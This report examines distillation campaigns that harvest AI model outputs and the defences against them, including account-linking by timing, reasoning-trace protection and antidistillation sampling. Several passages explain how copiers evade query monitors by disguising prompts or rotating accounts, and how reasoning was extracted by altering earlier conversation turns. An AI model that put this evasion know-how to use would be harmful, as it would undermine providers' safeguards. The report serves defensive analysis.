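Escaping detection can reduce what a copier learns. Khilar trained SmolLM2 on 3,000 pairs from each of several kinds of campaign. Before training, the model could hardly do the maths. The first three detection rates below come from the later weeks, and the last comes from the development weeks.

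| Campaign | Caught by the hollowed version | Gain (percentage points) | Share of the first campaign's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated maths questions | 100% | 10.4 | 100% |
| Half diluted with ordinary prompts | 57% | 7.6 | 73% |
| Real users' prompts, with more maths than usual | 4% | 2.2 | 21% |
| Maths questions reworded to resemble users' prompts | About 0% | 4.4 | 42% |

The campaigns that escaped all the detectors achieved at most 42% of the gain from the easily detected one. They had too few prompts that were both useful for training and similar to what ordinary users send. The campaign that reached 42% contained the equivalent of only 151 different questions.

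Liu and colleagues also found that avoiding the monitor made the students less accurate. They tested two campaigns that chose their queries to avoid it, both aimed at a model that classifies film reviews. When the campaigns made up 5% of traffic, detection fell from 84% to 70% for one and 78% for the other. The students' accuracy fell from 76% to about 67%. Guessing would get about half of the reviews right, so the students lost around a third of their advantage over guessing. When the campaigns made up 10% or more of traffic, the monitor caught all of them.

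The 42% figure comes from one small test, with a single 360-million-parameter student, one benchmark and two training runs per campaign, so it is not a general upper limit. A gain of 4.4 points means about 18 more correct answers out of 400. The answers came from existing datasets and logs, not from a live teacher, and a small model had reworded the questions. Khilar notes that a stronger model might imitate users much better.

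Relays don't face the same shortage of prompts, because their customers keep supplying new ones. If 1.48% of Moonshot's almost 300,000 forwarded requests concerned maths, the same share as in WildChat, that would be about 4,400 genuine maths prompts in ten days. Khilar had 2,933 for the third campaign in the table. A relay whose customers mostly write software would have far more material for training a coding model. These requests would already look ordinary, so the copier would lose nothing to disguise.

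More capable students may also learn just as much when the queries are disguised. Qwen2.5-0.5B already had some ability in maths, and after 900 pairs it gained 8.6 points from plain maths questions and 11.2 from natural-looking ones. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that disguise reduced the gain. On harder problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned slightly less from diluted data. In a single run with 4,000 pairs, it gained 9.6 points, compared with 11.6 from undiluted data. A large model can still lack the most difficult skills, and disguise might reduce how well it learns them.

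The companies that Anthropic accuses have capable models of their own, and at least Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi had customers whose requests they could send to Claude. The 42% figure is therefore least likely to hold for these companies.

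## From an alarm to linked accounts and a response

An alarm based on queries usually flags only some of the accounts in a campaign. Khilar's first monitor flagged 12% to 31% of the colluding accounts. Banning only those accounts leaves most of the campaign running and alerts its operator, so the provider needs to find the other accounts before it acts.

### Payment, network and request records

The most direct links between accounts come from records the provider already keeps. Accounts may share a payment card or network address, or their requests may carry the same unusual details about the software that sent them. Anthropic relied on such evidence in February. One proxy network it described managed more than 20,000 accounts at once, so a single shared detail can sometimes expose much of a campaign.

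A link between accounts is stronger evidence of collusion when fewer unrelated customers share it. Strangers rarely pay with the same card, but thousands of students may use one university's network address. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a campaign, and sharing an address with a known colluder is 50 times as common among colluders as among honest customers. The link then raises the odds that an account is colluding from 1:999 to 50:999, a probability of about 5%, so most linked accounts are still honest. A second, independent link of the same strength raises the odds to 2,500:999, a probability of about 71%.

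This works only if the links are independent. A company's accounts may share both a card and an address because its employees work in one office, and then the second link adds almost no evidence. Following chains of links is also risky. If one colluder logs in from a university, tracing every shared address from that account brings in the whole campus.

Khilar notes that a determined copier can remove these traces, which leaves the provider with what the accounts ask and when they ask it.

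### Accounts that take turns

A second paper by Khilar, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, links accounts using the times when each request arrived and its answer finished. Most harvesting programs run several workers at once. Each worker sends a request, waits to save the whole answer, and then sends the next request, often through a different account. The code that picks the account is called the dispatcher.

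Suppose eight workers share 40 accounts. No more than eight requests are ever in progress, and when one account goes idle, its worker soon starts using another. Forty separate customers would not take turns like this, because one customer stopping work doesn't cause another to start.

The occupancy ratio measures this:

$$R=\frac{\text{variance of the total number of requests in progress}}{\text{sum of the variances for the separate accounts}}.$$

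Independent accounts have a ratio of 1, because their variances simply add up. Now take *K* independent workers, each busy for a share *p* of the time, who pick at random among *M* accounts. The total number of requests in progress has variance $Kp(1-p)$. A given worker is using a given account with probability $p/M$, so each account's variance is $K\frac{p}{M}(1-\frac{p}{M})$, and all *M* accounts together give $Kp(1-\frac{p}{M})$. Therefore

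$$R=\frac{1-p}{1-p/M}.$$

With 40 accounts and workers busy 80% of the time, *R* is 0.2/0.98, or about 0.2, so the total varies about a fifth as much as it would for unrelated customers.

Other dispatchers leave different patterns. If all the workers go through one list of accounts in order, neighbouring accounts tend to be busy at overlapping times, and every account receives nearly the same number of requests.

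To find the other accounts in a campaign, the provider starts with the ones it has already identified and gives every other account three scores. The first is high if the account is busy when the known accounts are idle. The second counts how often the account starts a request within a second after a known account's answer ends, or a known account starts one within a second after this account's answer ends. The third is high if the account is busy at the same moments as the known accounts. The provider then hides each known account in turn and checks which score is best at finding it. It ranks the remaining accounts by that score, so it doesn't need to know in advance how the copier's software works.

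Khilar measured the rankings by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two campaign accounts come first and third in a list of five, they rank higher in five of the six possible comparisons with the unrelated accounts, so the AUC is 0.83.

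When 20% of a group's accounts were known, ranking the remaining accounts by timing gave an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for four kinds of software. The four kinds picked a random account for each request, assigned each task to an account by a fixed rule, sent every request through two accounts at once, or spread one company's work over its own accounts. The tests used 742 accounts on a live system that Khilar ran, and groups inserted among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts in logs from the platform Chutes. For several other kinds of software, the AUC was 0.64 to 0.81. For accounts used by one kind of AI agent, the ranking was no better than chance.

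A high AUC can still leave many unrelated accounts near the top of the list. At an AUC of 0.95, an average of 5% of the unrelated accounts rank above a colluding one. That is about 35 accounts out of 700, but 50,000 out of a million. Even in a test with only 703 accounts, where the software chose accounts at random and the provider took as many top-ranked accounts as the campaign really had, only 72% of those taken belonged to the campaign. A large provider would therefore need to narrow the search first, for instance to accounts that share a payment or network detail with the known ones.

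Queries can also help find the remaining accounts. In Khilar's October paper, the provider knew 30% of the colluders and looked for accounts whose topics deviated from normal traffic in the same direction as theirs. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign. But the thresholds came from the test traffic itself, and the method was given the campaign's size, which a real provider wouldn't know. 30% is also a generous starting point, since it is close to the most that the first alarm ever identified.

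### What timing can't show

Timing can't single out a campaign whose requests are timed like those of separate honest programs, or a relay whose accounts follow the independent habits of its users. Query monitoring has the same limit when an innocent group's traffic is identical to a campaign's. Timing also failed to find the rotating groups that Khilar had inserted into the Chutes logs when the search had no known accounts to start from.

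Legitimate companies can cause false positives because timing links their accounts too. Khilar's tests included a company with four workers and ten accounts, which timing linked with an AUC of 1.00, more reliably than the accounts of any simulated campaign. The Chutes logs also contained two groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, with nearly identical numbers of requests in each account. Khilar's classifier identified both as relays. Timestamps can show that a relay's accounts share software, but not whether anyone trained a model on the answers.

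A provider can strengthen the evidence with an experiment. For each answer to a suspected account, it flips a secret coin and, on heads, delays the end of the answer by a fraction of a second. If the worker sends its next request from another account, that request also arrives later after heads than after tails. To test whether chance could explain the difference, the provider reshuffles the recorded coin flips 999 times and recalculates the difference each time. If no reshuffling gives a difference as large as the real one, the *p*-value is 1 in 1,000. This figure is exact because the provider itself made the flips random.

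In one test, delays of 150 milliseconds slowed answers by 76 milliseconds on average, so honest customers would barely notice. The experiment works on common software, but a copier can easily disrupt it, so a negative result doesn't prove anyone innocent.

### Reviewing the accounts and acting on them

A person therefore has to review the linked accounts before the provider takes drastic action. The reviewer can check whether one organisation openly owns them, whether it has a product that would explain the requests, and whether the account holders gave false names. A false identity is much stronger evidence of copying than a narrow subject, because benchmark testers and homework groups also send requests on narrow subjects.

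The response can depend on how sure the reviewer is. An identity check takes an honest customer a few minutes, while a ban can stop a business from working. If only 15% of flagged accounts are colluding, as in the earlier example with a million accounts, most bans would affect honest customers. Temporary limits slow harvesting while the reviewer gathers more evidence, and the provider can easily lift them.

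Providers can also make false accounts harder to open. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which Anthropic said were the routes fraudulent customers exploited most often. Students and new companies may have the most trouble meeting stricter requirements because they have fewer documents.

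In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended checks on account usage, which give a reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on the content of the queries. Khilar notes that their advisory also describes campaigns that switch automatically to another way of reaching the model when one fails. Banning accounts one by one works poorly against such software, but a provider that has linked the accounts can ban them together. Anthropic's experience with Alibaba suggests that even this may not end a campaign, because Alibaba moved to a second pool of accounts after losing nearly 5,000.

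A copier can also move to a different provider. Relays often sell several companies' models, so an address or payment method that one provider has linked to a campaign may turn up in another's records. Since April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have exchanged such information through the Frontier Model Forum. The Tribune reports that Anthropic wants cloud platforms to take part too. That makes sense because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude and may know more than Anthropic about who is paying for it.

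The US government may have evidence that no company has, since the White House memorandum of April 2026 referred to the government's own information. A provider that receives a tip should still check it against its own logs.

Going to court is harder. Sokhansanj argues in a commentary, also published by the legal research institute LawAI, that trade-secret claims over distillation are very unlikely to succeed under current American law. Sokhansanj considers using false identities a more serious legal matter than breaching terms, so records that link fraudulent accounts may be more useful in court than any analysis of the prompts.

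### What Anthropic measured in October

The largest published success against copying came on 12 October 2026, when Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence suggesting that new methods cut the amount of data copiers harvest by around 90% to 99%.

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic's measure, "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", fell by a factor of 10 to 100, or by 90% to 99%. Anthropic did not measure how many ordinary prompts and answers copiers collected, so the figure may not apply to those pairs, which are the main subject of this report.

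The defences also concentrate on reasoning. Claude's API returns its reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue from it. Copiers had found ways to make Claude reveal this reasoning by altering the earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that the conversation still matches the one that produced the reasoning. On several models, only the account that created the reasoning, or an officially linked account, can use it, so a banned copier cannot carry it over to a new account.

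Anthropic also uses two classifiers, models trained to recognise extraction attempts, and bans accounts. It banned tens of thousands, often less than two hours after an account joined a campaign. Bans are the part of this response most likely to reduce the harvesting of plain pairs. An account making 857 exchanges a day, the average on Alibaba's busiest day, would collect only about 71 before a ban at two hours, so a copier would need about 14,000 accounts to get a million exchanges. Faster accounts would collect more, and accounts that the classifiers never notice could keep collecting.

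Even for reasoning traces, the reduction is hard to interpret. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the count would also fall if copiers switched to a less visible method. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that the figure covers Anthropic's own platform and doesn't show that copiers have given up or stayed away from other providers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the results come from internal evaluations and that Anthropic acknowledges it doesn't know how long the protection will last.

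Even a large percentage reduction can leave many exchanges. If the same reduction applied to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain, far more than the 59,029 requests that s1 needed. The reduction would matter more to a company that wants data on many difficult skills than to one that only wants to bring out a skill its model already has.

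OpenAI has reported a similar improvement in protecting hidden reasoning. In an internal test described in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers that adapted to the defences tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. These rates measure how hard the safeguards are to break, while Anthropic's figure measures what happened in its traffic. OpenAI also warns that even when the reasoning is protected, training on many harmless visible answers could teach another model skills that are useful for cyberattacks.

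### What honest customers pay

Anthropic says the false-positive rate of its safeguards is below 0.1%. The classifiers judge requests, so this probably means they wrongly block fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000. A developer whose coding agent sends 857 requests a day could then have up to six wrongly blocked each week. But the errors probably aren't spread evenly across customers. A few whose work resembles extraction, such as researchers who study how models reason, may get many of them, while most customers get none.

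Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude produced no answer. The charge makes repeated attempts more expensive for a copier, but a wrongly blocked customer pays it too. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic charges only where the filter's error rate is below 0.1%. The sums are probably small. At the $3 per million input tokens assumed earlier, a request with 100,000 tokens of code costs 30 cents. Losing the answer halfway through a long task could cost the customer much more.

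The rule about unchanged conversations also affects honest developers. Many programs shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools during a task, and any of these can now produce an error. Developers can have the API drop the affected reasoning instead, but without it Claude can write far more tokens, which increases the bill. Anthropic applied the rule first to new accounts, where it sees the most abuse, and extended it to all accounts with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

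Anthropic has also given up revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, worth between $3 million and $15 million per trillion at the prices assumed earlier. A provider with less revenue might find that loss harder to accept, particularly if its detectors were less accurate and more of the customers it lost were honest.

### Making the answers worse for training

A provider could instead change its answers so that they teach a student model less. This wouldn't require finding the copiers, but every customer would get the altered answers. The change is useful only if it hurts student models much more than it hurts customers.

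Jiang tested nine such changes in *DistillGuard*, using the same prompts, teacher and student throughout. Three had another model paraphrase the answers, lightly or heavily. Three replaced a share of the answers with wrong ones. The other three removed the working from each answer or cut answers off at a fixed length. Jiang then tested the students on mathematics (MATH-500), programming (HumanEval+) and conversation (MT-Bench, scored out of 10), and measured how much each change lowered the teacher's scores.

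| Change to the answers | Student's maths | Student's programming | Student's conversation | Average loss in the teacher's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 0% |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
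| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Removing the working was the only change that made a large difference to any student's score. It more than halved the student's maths score but left its programming score intact, perhaps because a finished program already contains most of the reasoning a student needs. The other differences in programming scores are small enough to be chance, since the best student solved only eight more of the test's 164 problems than the worst.

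Some changes harmed customers more than copiers. Paraphrasing lowered the teacher's programming score by 9% to 12%, because the paraphrasing model broke some of the code. When 30% of the answers were wrong, the teacher's maths score fell by 23.5%, while the student's fell by 1.2 percentage points.

When the working was removed, the student may have done badly partly because it had trained on damaged answers. The teacher's own maths score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the working after the teacher has solved a problem shouldn't change the final answer, so a fall this large suggests that the procedure also lost or garbled many answers. Jiang's figures are also a poor guide to how much protection providers get from hiding a separate reasoning trace while still returning a full explanation, which is a different method.

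Jiang compared each student with one trained on unaltered answers. This baseline is also a problem, because the student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was already good at these tasks. A defence can look useless because the student learned just as much despite it, or because the student had little left to learn. A student that started without the skill would give a clearer test.

### Choosing words that mislead a student

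A more precise method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. It changes how the teacher picks each token. A stand-in student model is used to estimate how much every possible next token would harm a student's training, and the teacher then favours the harmful ones. Leaving temperature aside, if *p* is a token's normal probability and *h* its estimated harm, the new probability is proportional to

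$$p\,e^{\lambda h}.$$

The provider sets the strength $\lambda$, and a value of zero leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and only the second is harmful, with *h* = 1. At $\lambda$ = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.40, 0.52 and 0.08. The teacher's most likely token is now the second, which was originally almost as likely as the first. Over a long answer, these small changes add up.

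Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, put the original effect at roughly a 40% loss in the student's accuracy for a 20% loss in the teacher's. That is a better trade-off than Jiang found for most simpler changes, but few customers would willingly pay for a model that was 20% less accurate.

The researchers then tested the method again with the same models and 5,231 school maths problems. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages. When they deleted these passages before training, the student's accuracy rose well above the original result, with no further requests to the teacher. The original evaluation had assumed that a copier would train on the answers unedited, although people who built ordinary instruction datasets were already cleaning theirs.

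Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about such a defence means little unless it specifies the copier. They describe a copier by the number of requests it can send, the number of different prompts it has, and what the API lets it do and see. The first two can differ a great deal. A copier with few good prompts but many requests can resend a prompt if the first answer was wrong. The third depends on details that a provider may regard as mere conveniences. Some APIs, for instance, let customers write the opening words of the model's response, and changing this feature alone changed the verdict on antidistillation sampling. Anthropic removed the feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

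Most published tests, including Jiang's, use a copier who sends each prompt once and doesn't clean the answers. A defence that fails against this copier would also fail against a more careful one, but success is much weaker evidence that the defence works. Many defences meant to protect image classifiers from misleading pictures, for example, failed once attackers adapted to them.

Companies already use some of these methods. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code showed that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, inserted descriptions of tools that don't exist and summarised the reasoning between Claude's actions. No published test shows how much either measure weakens a student model. Their value also depends on the provider's bans and usage limits, which determine how many requests a copier has left to work around an altered answer.
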